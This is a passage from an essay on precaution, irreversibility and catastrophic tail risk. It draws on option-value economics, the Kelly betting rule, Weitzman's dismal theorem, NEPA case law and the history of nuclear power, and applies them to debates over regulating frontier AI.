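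Economists also disagree about how general the case for early precaution is. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that use the same product, whose damage grows with total use. In one, scientists will learn more about the damage, while in the other they will not. The society that expects to learn more has a reason to relax now, because it can adjust its efforts once it knows the facts. It also has a reason for restraint, because heavy use now would leave it more exposed if the news were bad. They conclude that the prospect of learning justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence" is more than twice their aversion to risk. Risk aversion measures how much people dislike a gamble, and prudence measures how strongly a riskier future makes them save. If *v* is the usefulness of consumption to a person, the condition is

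−*v*‴/*v*″ > 2 × (−*v*″/*v*′).

In a family of utility functions that economists often use, where aversion to proportional risks is a constant *γ*, this holds only if *γ* is below 1, and economists commonly assume higher values. Gollier and colleagues describe their conditions as "quite restrictive but plausible".

Narain and colleagues think this understates how often irreversibility favors delay. They argue that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for irreversibility to favor flexibility, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. The dispute is over choices of degree, such as how much of a pollutant to emit. The original 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices and is more secure. Releasing a particular AI model is close to an all-or-nothing choice, while deciding how much computing power developers may use is a matter of degree. The simple argument for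 waiting is therefore more reliable for a single release than for the pace of a whole industry.

Sunstein's point that precautions create their own risks also applies to irreversible harms. Some American appeals courts, he writes, used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and would readily halt a project. But they made an exception when halting it would also cause irreparable environmental damage. For example, closing a logging road would stop foresters from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. The Supreme Court rejected the general presumption in the 1980s and told judges to weigh the harms on each side.

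Yet there was a sensible idea behind halting projects early. In a 1989 case, Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, observed that officials are reluctant to tear down what they have built, so an environmental study will hardly influence them if they do it only when a project is nearly finished. A project can become irreversible in practice long before it is physically irreversible. The same could happen with a regulatory agency, or with an AI system that millions of people had come to depend on, even if a company could switch it off in a minute.

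### Ball's argument about early rules

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who was the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, has made the most developed argument that AI regulation could be hard to reverse. In a September 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he put the chance of superintelligence within twenty years at 80 to 90 percent. He worries that AI companies could become too powerful and that most people could lose any economic role, but he thinks a model is unlikely to turn against humanity of its own accord.

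Ball objects to most proposals because "regulation invites path dependency", meaning that early rules limit what people can do later. One of his examples is open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks it might prevent a few companies from gaining enormous power, and that early rules might cripple it. But he admits that it could also be a terrible idea. Since nobody knows yet, he does not want a law to settle the question by accident.

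Another example is how AI systems will learn new skills on the job. Developers might give a model a huge working memory, and regulators could then treat it much like today's models. Or developers might find a way for the model to keep changing itself as it works, so that the system people use in June is no longer the one inspectors approved in January. The two approaches would need quite different rules, and Ball does not want to choose the rules before he knows which approach developers will use.

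This is an option-value argument applied to regulation instead of logging. It should appeal to anyone who accepts the complaint against vetoes, since Americans still live with procedures that legislators wrote in the 1970s for other purposes. Rules also last because organized groups that benefit from them will fight their repeal. In Wiblin's summary of the interview, Ball expects screenwriters, therapists and teachers' unions to use AI rules to protect their jobs, and a central regulator to fall under the influence of such groups. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, also worry that people will exploit a lack of scientific evidence for demagogy or protectionism.

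In the worked example, suppose a one-period halt would certainly reveal the truth but might never end, because an agency or an industry finds it convenient. Waiting is then better than deploying now only if the chance of a permanent halt is below 2/9, or about 22 percent. People who have watched a temporary rule last for fifty years may well think the chance is higher. The case for a pause therefore needs to include a believable way to end it.

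Ball's record illustrates waiting and then acting. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, the California bill on frontier models. Within about a month of the bill's last amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball concluded that dangerous abilities might arrive sooner than he had thought, and in 2025 he supported a somewhat lighter successor, SB 53. He told 80,000 Hours that little was lost by waiting, because no catastrophe happened that SB 1047 would have prevented. The absence of a catastrophe is real but weak evidence for his policy, because even if the chance of one that year had been 5 percent, there would most likely have been none.

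Wiblin replies that governments may act too late. They need time to hire experts and set up inspections, and if they wait until the danger is clear, it may already have arrived. He adds that officials can learn from early rules by trying a modest version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it every year. This would be the regulatory equivalent of the small trial, but it works only if officials do revise the rules, and Wiblin acknowledges that governments tend to pass a law and then leave it alone.

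They disagree less than this suggests. Ball accepts small steps that would be useful in almost any future, including transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. He also favors acting early against threats that people understand well. For example, engineers don't have to wait for quantum computers that can break today's encryption before replacing it, because mathematicians already know how such an attack would work. When people understand a threat poorly, he would hold off on ambitious rules, as Hammond would. Both sides could accept a rule that makes developers report what they find, since it would be easy to repeal and would help everyone learn.

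Ball's argument is less persuasive if it treats a bad law as equivalent to a permanent disaster. Repealing a law may take decades and a great deal of money, but it remains possible as long as there are voters and legislators. Path dependence comes closest to irreversibility in the case he fears most, where a rule helps a few companies gain so much power that nobody can later take it from them. That would be a strong reason to reject such a rule, but not every early rule.

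Giving up flexibility can be useful. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer toward the Sirens. Sunstein calls the benefit of limiting one's own future choices "precommitment value" and notes that constitutions work this way. A legislature that expects heavy lobbying from AI companies might want a rule that is hard to repeal. That difficulty would protect a good rule but prolong the harm from a mistaken one, so legislators should be surer of a rule before they entrench it.

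### A building, a species and a file

Whether demolishing a building is irreversible can depend on what people valued about it. When a city lets someone demolish a plain apartment block, the owner can usually put up another that serves the same purpose. The residents lose their homes for a few years and can't get that time back, but the harm is mostly repairable. Builders could also copy a demolished medieval church stone by stone, but many people would say that the copy, like the artificial river, lacks the history that made the original valuable. Others would be content with a good copy. After the Second World War the Poles rebuilt the Old Town of Warsaw, and visitors now treasure the reconstruction.

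An extinct species is a clearer case of both kinds of loss. People lose a unique form of life and whatever they might later have learned from it, including any medicines. But extinction is not always bad, and hardly anyone regrets that health workers wiped out smallpox in the wild. Governments nevertheless kept samples of the virus in two high-security laboratories, partly so that scientists could study it if needed. Keeping the samples preserves that option, but also a small risk that the virus will escape. Governments could still destroy the samples later, but they could not easily reverse that decision.

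A person who withholds a file can still publish it later, but publishing can't reliably be undone, because other people may copy the file before the publisher deletes it. Publishing is therefore a clear example of lost flexibility, even though it destroys nothing. The same is true of an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once a developer has let the public download them.

Most published files do no harm, and the harm from one that does may be possible to remedy. If a company accidentally publishes its customers' passwords, it can't recall them, but it can make everyone choose new ones. If a laboratory publishes instructions for making a deadly virus, there may be no comparable remedy. An irreversible publication therefore doesn't always lead to irreversible harm. The decision to hold something back should depend on what people could still do after its release, as well as on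 whether they could take it back.

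## Catastrophic tail risk and ruin

Many people who fear frontier AI would hold it back even if nobody could learn anything by waiting. Their case depends on how bad the harm would be, which is separate from whether anyone could undo it.

The Great Depression was a catastrophe, but American output, which fell by more than a quarter in four years, regained its old level before the end of the decade. Felling a 400-year-old oak to widen a road is irreversible, since nobody alive will see another tree reach that age, but it is hardly a catastrophe. Human extinction would be both catastrophic and irreversible. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) sets out a principle for catastrophes alongside its principle about keeping options open.

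A catastrophic tail risk is a small or uncertain probability of an extremely large loss. The name comes from probability graphs, where the rarest outcomes lie in the tail. Such a risk can call for extra caution for any of three reasons. The expected loss may be large even though disaster is unlikely. The disaster may be ruin, a loss after which no further attempts are possible. Or there may be deep uncertainty, where nobody has well-founded probabilities. People who worry about AI often fail to distinguish these reasons, but each depends on different facts.

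### Expected loss

Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 80,000 deaths, about twice the number who die on American roads in a year. The most likely toll is zero, so a government that ignored the danger would probably never regret it or give its voters reason to complain.

This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and a supporter of building first can accept all of it. It applies the same formula to AI and apartment blocks, and gets different answers only because the numbers differ. But the numbers are hard to find. If the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 percent, and a licensing rule would cut it by a tenth, the rule would save an expected eight million lives. If the chance is one in a million, the same proportional cut would save an expected 800 lives. That might still justify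 a modest rule, but not one that held up medical research for several years.

Anyone who relies on expected loss therefore needs to estimate the probability of disaster and how far the proposed measure would lower it. The first estimate can be rough, as long as the probability is clearly above or below the point at which the expected loss outweighs the expected gain.

Some people also count everyone who would be born in later centuries, which makes the loss from extinction vastly larger. The argument then works at much lower probabilities, but it also becomes less selective, because a suspected one-in-a-billion risk of extinction from almost any technology could justify a large sacrifice.

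### Alexander's coin game

Alexander uses a gambling problem to argue against treating AI like other technologies. A gambler with $1,000 can bet repeatedly on a coin at even odds, with a 75 percent chance of winning each time. These terms are very favorable, but the gambler must decide how much to stake. The results after five bets are as follows.

| Stake on each bet | Average final sum | Median final sum | Chance of losing everything |
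|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,003 | None |
| Half of what the gambler has | $3,052 | $2,531 | None |
| All of what the gambler has | $7,594 | $0 | 76% |

(Alexander gives the average for $1 stakes as $1,008, but this is a slip. Each bet gains 50 cents on average, so five of them gain $2.50.)

Staking everything on every bet has by far the highest average payoff, but that average comes entirely from the 24 percent chance of winning all five bets and leaving with $32,000. Otherwise the gambler leaves with nothing, and the chance of losing everything grows the longer the game lasts.

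The Kelly rule, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, avoids this by maximizing the average logarithm of the gambler's money. If the chance of winning is *p* and the gambler stakes a fraction *f*, the rule chooses *f* to maximize

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

At even odds, the fraction to bet is *f* = 2*p* − 1, which is one half when the chance of winning is 75 percent. The gambler still has a 37 percent chance of ending the five bets with less than $1,000, but always has money left to bet.

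Alexander thinks most new technologies are good bets on which civilization stakes only part of what it has. If it tries ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly, some people die in accidents and everyone else enjoys the successes. With a technology that could destroy the world, civilization stakes everything. If it tries ten of those at even odds, the chance that all ten go well is 1 in 1,024.

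This example is striking largely because it assumes even odds. If each technology had a 1 percent chance of ending the world, humanity would survive all ten about 90 percent of the time. Still, small risks add up when people keep taking them. A civilization that took Aaronson's 2 percent risk 35 times would more likely than not be destroyed. Ordinary losses are different, because a city that makes a mistake with one housing project can still build the next.

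### What the readers objected to

Several of Alexander's readers pointed out that the Kelly rule is right only for someone with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Alexander had asked readers to imagine a gambler with linear utility, for whom every dollar is worth the same. That gambler should stake everything every time, because doing so gives the highest average payoff. One reader defended the rule by noting that, over enough rounds, a Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction. But a gambler with linear utility wouldn't care, because a tiny chance of an immense fortune would make up for near-certain poverty.

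The objection is correct about the mathematics, but linear utility is hard to accept when humanity is at stake. It would mean accepting a 49 percent chance of extinction for a 51 percent chance of doubling everything of value. Logarithmic utility is too cautious. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, it rules out any gamble that could lose everything, however small the chance. Another reader asked whether physicists should stop looking for new particles in case an experiment destroys the universe. Someone who finds both answers absurd must treat extinction as extremely but not infinitely bad, and so must estimate its probability. The coin game shows why a high average can be a poor guide, but not how much risk to accept.

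A further objection was that the gain from AI might be far larger than the amount staked. If a win pays *b* dollars for each dollar staked, the Kelly stake becomes *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b*. As *b* grows without limit, the stake in Alexander's game rises from one half of the bettor's money toward three quarters, so it never reaches all of it.

The most useful objection was that "AI research" is a series of separate bets, including the chess program Stockfish, ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. A Kelly gambler stakes a little, sees what happens, and stakes more as the winnings grow. On this reading, the Kelly rule recommends going ahead in steps and slowing down if something goes wrong, which is close to what build-first supporters want.

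Most AI research can be compared to a series of small bets, but the comparison fails for any project that could lose everything by itself. A gambler can limit his losses by betting only a dollar, but a developer who spends very little on training a system does not thereby limit the harm it could do if it escaped human control. The record of earlier bets is also useful only if the odds stay the same, and success with chess programs is weak evidence of the odds for a machine that can outwit the people testing it.

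One reader reversed the argument, saying that refusing a technology is the real 100 percent bet. This is wrong in the coin game, because a gambler who sits out a round keeps the whole $1,000. But civilization may be in danger even if it doesn't build, so avoiding ruin can be a reason to build. The same discussion raised the possibility of a 10 percent chance that nuclear war destroys civilization in the next century. If advanced AI would halve that danger, humanity would be more likely to survive the century by accepting a one-time risk from AI of up to about 5 percent.

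Applying the ruin argument to AI requires knowing that a failure could leave nobody able to recover, and that developers can't divide the gamble into steps whose losses they can survive. It also requires comparing the danger with whatever else might ruin humanity in the meantime. A very bad but survivable AI disaster would not count as ruin, though its expected loss might justify caution.

### Maximin and the worst case

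Calculating an expected loss or a Kelly stake requires knowing the odds, as Alexander's gambler does. Under deep uncertainty, nobody knows them. One rule that needs no probabilities is maximin, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that releasing a system could bring anything from a gain of 10 to a loss of 120, while withholding it could bring anything from no change to a loss of 5. Maximin favors withholding it, because a loss of 5 is less bad than a loss of 120.

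The rule would give the same answer if the possible gain were ten million instead of 10. The philosopher John Rawls, who made the rule famous, thought it reasonable only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, and face other options with outcomes they could hardly accept. AI may meet the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. But its supporters expect it to cure diseases and end poverty, and a person with a fatal illness cares a great deal about gains above the minimum.

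Maximin also provides no basis for choosing between two options with the same worst case. If AI might kill everyone, but so might a pandemic that AI could have stopped, maximin ranks building and not building equally.

*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) argues that precautions against the worst case make sense when catastrophic outcomes are possible. This principle is more flexible than maximin because it leaves room to consider what the precautions cost. Sunstein gives three foundations for it: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians may delay without good reason when a precaution's costs are immediate and its benefits lie in the distant future, and risk differs from uncertainty. He applies the principle mainly to climate change, but also to bird flu, genetically modified food, endangered species and terrorism.

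The arguments that people overlook expected value and that politicians delay action are reasons to do ordinary cost-benefit analysis properly. Only the distinction between risk and uncertainty could justify more caution than a good estimate of the expected loss would support. The argument about politicians also fits AI less well than climate change. If superintelligence is a few years away, as some forecasters believe, politicians now in office would live to see the benefits of precaution, though they might still prefer to leave the burden to someone else.

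The principle sets no threshold for how likely a catastrophe must be to count as possible. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI, through the precautionary principle and the human right to life. They accept that scientists have reached no consensus on the probability, but say that people generally agree it is above zero. The same could be said of the particle experiment, so the legal duty would need some way to tell a serious possibility from one that nobody can strictly exclude.

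Officials can also estimate the probability of disaster when experts disagree. Suppose one expert puts it at one in a million and another at 10 percent, and a minister trusts them equally. The minister's own estimate should then be the average, about 5 percent. To get it down to one in 100,000, the minister would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure that the alarmed expert is wrong. An official who says that nobody knows the risk, and then acts as if it were zero, is making at least as strong an assumption.

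Deep uncertainty therefore strengthens the case for caution about AI only if there is some reason to think a catastrophe could happen, such as a believable account of how control would fail. The worst outcome of the precaution must also be less bad than the worst outcome of the technology. Finally, the uncertainty must affect the decision. If every credible estimate of the risk is high enough to justify a measure, or every one is too low, the decision doesn't need a special rule for uncertainty.

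### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) tried to show that ordinary economics already requires great caution in such cases, even without maximin. His argument concerns what people can learn about rare disasters from limited evidence.

In a normal distribution, the bell curve, the probability of an outcome falls very quickly with its distance from the average. A result more than four standard deviations below the average occurs about three times in 100,000, and one more than eight below occurs about six times in ten quadrillion. In a fat-tailed distribution, the probability falls much more slowly. If it falls with the cube of the distance, for example, doubling the distance makes a result only eight times rarer.

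Weitzman points out that a forecast based on a bell curve has thin tails only if the forecaster knows how wide the curve is. People have to estimate the width from a finite number of observations, few of which are of disasters. They must therefore average over many possible curves, including some very wide ones. The result has a fat tail even if every individual curve has thin tails, because the widest curves dominate the average at the extremes.

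He combines this with the assumption that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are, without limit. Let *y* be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, so that a large negative *y* means near-total collapse. Let *f*(*y*) be its probability density, *γ* people's aversion to risk and *β* a discount for time. The amount of consumption people would give up today for one certain unit in the future is then, on average,

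E[*M*] = *β* ∫ e^(−*γy*) *f*(*y*) d*y*.

As *y* falls, the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, while the probability of *y* shrinks only as a power of *y*. The growth in value eventually outpaces the fall in probability, so the integral is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the integral finite.

Infinity is not a usable answer, so Weitzman puts a floor under consumption. He ties the floor to a number *λ*, which expresses how much people would pay to reduce the chance that civilization ends. If *λ* is 1,000, people would want about 1 percent more consumption in return for accepting a one-in-100,000 chance of the end. The dismal theorem says that the answer still grows without limit as *λ* does:

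lim (*λ* → ∞) E[*M* | *λ*] = ∞.

In practice, the result depends on *λ*, which nobody can measure. With *γ* at 2 and *λ* at 1,000, Weitzman calculates that people should give up 83 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. The same formula gives 33 percent if *λ* is 100 and 98 percent if it is 10,000.

Weitzman calls this a "generalized precautionary principle" and asks whether it would freeze all progress if taken literally. He says he doesn't know the full answer, and wants to judge each case by how much people know about the worst outcomes. Astronomers have good data on asteroids, which makes the tail of that risk thin. He is also fairly relaxed about genetically modified crops, because nature has already tried countless mutations, though the essayist Nassim Taleb later used the idea of ruin to argue against the crops. For climate change,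 Weitzman finds neither enough data nor a reassuring theory.

His list of other possible catastrophes includes "runaway computer systems". He rated all of them well below climate change, but said this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition". He also wrote long before the current models existed. By his test, superintelligence looks worse than asteroids or crops, because nobody has observed such a machine or has a theory of how much damage it could do. But his test measures ignorance about the extremes, and people can be just as ignorant about a danger that doesn't exist.

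### Nordhaus and Pindyck reply

William Nordhaus, who built some of the best-known economic models of climate change, responded almost at once with *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009). He granted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he tested those conditions with a simpler model and some history.

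In the simpler model, the chance that consumption falls to a fraction *x* of its normal level, or lower, is proportional to *x*^*k*. A small *k* means a fat tail, but the expected harm is infinite only if risk aversion is at least 1 + *k*. If *k* is 3, a collapse that leaves half as much consumption is eight times rarer. With risk aversion of 4, it is also eight times worse, so each further halving adds as much expected harm as the one before, and the total grows without limit. With risk aversion of 2, it is only twice as bad, and the total stays finite.

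To estimate *k*, Nordhaus examined economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Declines of more than half were surprisingly common, at 1.1 percent of country-years. But his estimates of *k* mostly lay between about 2.3 and 4.5, so risk aversion would have to be well above the usual value of 2 for the theorem to apply. These data are reasonable evidence about wars and oil shocks but weaker evidence about extinction, because each country could trade with and receive aid from the rest of the world, and no historical record can include human extinction.

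Nordhaus also criticizes the assumption that an extra dollar becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. He argues that it would require the world to pay for a $10 trillion program that could deflect a killer asteroid, even if the chance of the asteroid had a million zeros after the decimal point. The Kelly rule has the same difficulty with particle experiments. Nordhaus would treat such a catastrophe as extremely but not infinitely undesirable.

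Pindyck argued in a 2011 symposium that if the value of an extra dollar has an upper limit, the expected harm is finite even with a fat tail. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending on prevention than a fat-tailed one, because it may put more probability on outcomes that are very bad but short of total collapse. On this view, people who want precaution for AI need to show only that serious disasters of any kind are likely enough, whether or not the tail is fat.

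Weitzman had anticipated part of this. He accepted that setting a limit easily removes the infinity, but replied that the answer then depends on where the limit is set. In his contribution to the symposium, Weitzman (2011) says he is far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities. That emphasis seems right. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a calculation that leaves out the worst cases because their probabilities are vague, though it does not prove that people should pay almost anything to avoid a catastrophe. Nordhaus largely agrees, and includes "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify careful attention to the tails.

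Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about whether anything limits the damage. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not warm the planet by more than about 12°C, which would rule out the strict theorem. Weitzman had already replied in his paper that a limit on warming would not limit the harm, since nobody knows what such temperatures would do to an economy. Researchers have no data comparable to the ice cores for superintelligence.

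Nordhaus's most practical criticism is that the theorem contains no policies. It concerns how bad the future might be, but a government needs to know how much a particular measure would improve it. If no program could deflect the largest asteroids, they should not affect the budget for deflecting asteroids, however much damage they would do. The same applies to a pause in AI development. If one country stopped training its most capable models and another trained the same kind of system a year later, with no better safeguards, the pause would have done little to prevent the worst case.

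## Whether the harms of ordinary building are reversible, local and well understood

The exception argument assumes that people can repair, contain and foresee the harm that ordinary projects do, and for much building they can. In Hanania's *Scott Wiener on the YIMBY Victory in California*, the state senator who wrote SB 1047 explains that the owner of a rotting porch in San Francisco must satisfy environmental rules before fixing it. The harm from a badly repaired porch is very local and easy to reverse, and the harm from a badly planned apartment block is mostly of the same kind on a larger scale.

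The harms of dams, mines and power stations are harder to describe as reversible, local and well understood. Even housing can do lasting harm when enough of it is built, because a city can replace one block but can hardly redo a whole region of suburbs laid out for cars. The laws that build-first writers now blame for vetocracy were written in the belief that ordinary building did irreversible damage.

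### The irreversibility clause in American law

The *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or NEPA, begins by listing "high-density urbanization", which would include apartment blocks, and new technology among the pressures on nature. Congress required a detailed statement for every major federal action with significant environmental effects, covering, among other things, "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". The Forest Service calls a loss irreversible if it can never be undone, as with an extinct species or mined ore, and irretrievable if it lasts only for a time, like the timber that doesn't grow while a power line occupies the land.

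Congress narrowed the clause in 2023 to cover only commitments "of Federal resources". Agencies previously had to identify all irreversible commitments of resources, as Spies notes in a law firm's commentary. They must still describe unavoidable harm to private land, but they need not list it as irreversible. They also have to consider only "reasonably foreseeable" effects. The original list, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, did not have that limit.

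Another change in 2023 favored building. When an agency compares a project with doing nothing, it must now analyze the environmental harm of doing nothing. A review of a power line for wind farms should therefore count the smoke from the coal plants that would otherwise keep running.

Congress is still loosening environmental permitting rules. On December 1, 2026, it sent President Trump a bill that sets one-year and two-year deadlines for environmental reviews (EconoTimes, *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote*, 2026). Critics fear that shorter reviews and narrower access to the courts will let environmental harm go unexamined (Jones, *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle*, 2026).

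The clause has never set a minimum size for the losses it covers. Almost any large project permanently uses up something, if only fuel and concrete, so nearly every impact statement has a loss to list. Someone who says that AI is exceptional because its harms are irreversible is using a word that opponents of highways have been able to invoke for more than fifty years.

### A dam and a three-inch fish

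In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The reservoir would be over 30 miles long, and the project would supply enough electricity to heat 20,000 homes. Opponents sued under NEPA and held up the dam for 21 months, until the authority produced an adequate impact statement. In 1973, during that delay, a biologist found an unknown fish, the snail darter, in the stretch of river that the reservoir would flood. The authority searched more than 60 other watercourses and found no snail darters. A few months after the discovery, Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which forbids federal agencies to jeopardize the survival of a listed species.

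In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect an endangered species. The majority found that Congress had meant to halt extinctions whatever the cost. Congress had treated the value of a species as "incalculable", and the justices said they had no authority to weigh that value against even $100 million.

The committee behind the Act had used both ideas that Sunstein finds in talk of irreversible harm. Its members wrote that an undiscovered plant might contain a cure for cancer, an argument for keeping options open. They also described a genetic heritage whose worth nobody could calculate, which is closer to the idea of a unique loss. The trial judge had used irreversibility as a reason to finish the dam. He reasoned that Congress had irreversibly committed money to it for almost a decade and that abandoning it would waste about $53 million.

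Congress responded to the ruling by letting a committee of senior officials grant exemptions from the Act. The committee unanimously refused to exempt the Tellico Dam. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, pointed out that the dam wasn't worth finishing even without counting the money already spent on it. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam by law, and the authority filled the reservoir.

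The snail darter, whose feared extinction had stopped the dam, survived. Biologists moved some to other rivers and found more elsewhere, and the government took the fish off its list of threatened species in 2022. In 2025 Thomas Near and colleagues concluded from its genes and anatomy that it had never been a separate species. But the reservoir covered farmland and the sites of several Cherokee towns, including Echota, once the nation's sacred capital. People had foreseen this permanent loss, and much of the towns' archaeology was still unexplored when the court ruled.

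The Tellico Dam is a counterexample to the claim that people can foresee and reverse the harms of ordinary building. But the harm stayed in one valley, and Congress was able to change its mind more than once.

### Reviewing a technology before anyone uses it

NEPA's best-known uses concern a particular road or dam, but in 1973 a federal appeals court applied it to an entire technology, the breeder reactor. Ordinary reactors run on uranium-235, which is rare. A breeder turns the much more common uranium-238 into plutonium, and in about ten years it makes enough to refuel itself and start a second reactor. The Atomic Energy Commission was spending over $100 million a year on breeders and expected that by 2000 their generating capacity would match what the whole country had in 1973.

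The commission agreed to write an impact statement for each plant. It argued that a statement on the whole program would mean looking into a "crystal ball". Judge Wright (1973), in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc., Appellant, v. Atomic Energy Commission*, disagreed. Once developers have spent billions making a technology practical, he reasoned, the investment itself creates pressure to use it. By the time anyone knows the effects for certain, the decision has in practice already happened. But a statement written too early would be guesswork, so he proposed four questions for choosing the moment:

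- How likely is the technology to succeed commercially, and how soon?
- How much do people already know about its effects and about the alternatives?
- How far is the program committing resources for good and closing off other options?
- How severe will the effects be if it succeeds?

All four favored writing the statement immediately. The commission had already used forecasts reaching beyond 2000 to persuade Congress to pay for breeders, so it could hardly call forecasts of their waste impossible. The commission itself estimated that the country would have 600,000 cubic feet of highly radioactive waste by 2000, enough to fill about seven Olympic swimming pools. Wright wrote that the law requires "predictions, but not prophecy", and that one purpose of a statement is to show what is unknown.

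*Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs*, a 1973 legal commentary, says the decision went well beyond the court's earlier rulings. But Wright did not question the wisdom of the program, and the plaintiffs had not asked him to halt it. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court held that agencies need no impact statement for coal mining across a region unless someone has proposed a plan for the region. It also told judges not to use their own balancing test to decide when an agency must start writing a statement. NEPA applies to federal actions, so it would not cover a company that trains an AI model with its own money.

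Wright's reasoning resembles the case for early scrutiny of AI, but the later history of breeders supports it less well. The commission had forecast 49 commercial breeders in the 1980s, 453 in the 1990s and 733 in the decade after. American utilities built none of them. Congress cancelled the main demonstration plant in 1983, largely because of its cost, after the government had spent well over $1 billion. Investment had not made the technology unstoppable, and a careful review in 1973 would have studied the waste from more than 1,200 plants that never existed. That is a reason to keep early reviews cheap and easy to revise, but it doesn't show they are pointless, since the forecasts could have been right.

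### Nuclear power's record

Opponents of nuclear power feared the same combination of harms that supporters of the exception argument see in AI. Waste would stay dangerous for longer than any government had lasted, fallout would cross borders, and nobody knew how likely a meltdown was. This is why Aaronson chose nuclear power as his warning.

Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, a research group at Oxford, has compiled estimates of how many deaths each energy source causes through accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, which is roughly the electricity that 150,000 Europeans use in a year.

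| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Biomass | 4.6 |
| Gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

Nearly all hydropower deaths come from the 1975 collapse of the Banqiao dam in China, which may have killed 170,000 people. The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but it depends on how many cancer deaths are attributed to Chernobyl. The World Health Organization's estimate of about 9,000 eventual deaths would raise the rate to roughly 0.1. Greenpeace's estimate of 93,000 would raise it to about 1, which is still lower than the rate for gas.

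Opponents could fairly reply that an average over past decades is weak evidence about a rare disaster. But with reactors, people have seen something close to the worst case. The Chernobyl reactor had no proper containment building, and its core burned in the open for days. The government moved about 350,000 people out of the contaminated area, and part of it is still closed. Farmers in Wales faced restrictions on selling their sheep until 2012. The damage was permanent by any practical standard and reached far beyond one town. But the rest of Europe could still investigate the accident, and reactor designers could learn from it.

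Experts had also estimated the worst case in advance. In 1957 a study for the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a very bad accident would kill 3,400 people, and an update in the 1960s raised this to 45,000. Fukushima might have been worse. Naoto Kan, then Japan's prime minister, later said that the worst scenario he received involved evacuating 50 million people from the Tokyo region. These numbers are terrible but finite, and someone in 1965 could have compared the estimated deaths with the number of people coal smoke was killing.

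This comparison leaves out two dangers, deliberate attack and the spread of nuclear weapons. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has refused to discuss terrorism in its impact statements because it cannot quantify the risk, which treats an unknown probability as zero. As for weapons, India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A world with a thousand breeder reactors would have shipped plutonium routinely, and no table of deaths per terawatt-hour includes the chance of a nuclear war. Opponents of nuclear power reasonably feared the spread of weapons, and that fear is compatible with building ordinary reactors under strict control of their fuel.

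### Why reactors became so expensive

Build-first writers often say that regulation priced nuclear power out of the market. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) examines five decades of American data. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses, such as supervising workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that. But regulation can also raise soft costs, because when a rule changes halfway through construction, engineers have to redraw the plans while crews wait.

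Financing costs are just as hard to separate from delay. Suppose a reactor costs $5 billion in labor and materials, which the builder borrows and spends in equal amounts at the end of each year. At 10 percent interest, the debt on completion is $6.1 billion if construction takes five years and $8.0 billion if it takes ten. At 3 percent, the same delay raises the debt only from $5.3 billion to $5.7 billion. American builders faced long delays and very high interest rates together around 1980. Regulators can be blamed for the delay and central bankers for the interest, but most of the extra cost came from the combination of the two.

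Demand also mattered, because growth in electricity use slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Market design has since become another obstacle, because investors can't be confident of recovering their money over forty years where power companies sell at prices that change by the hour. Georgia's regulators let a utility charge its customers for two reactors at its Vogtle plant while they were still under construction. The utility finished them in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original cost estimate. The builders had started with incomplete designs and little recent experience. A veto doesn't explain most of the delay and extra cost, since Vogtle had its license by 2012.

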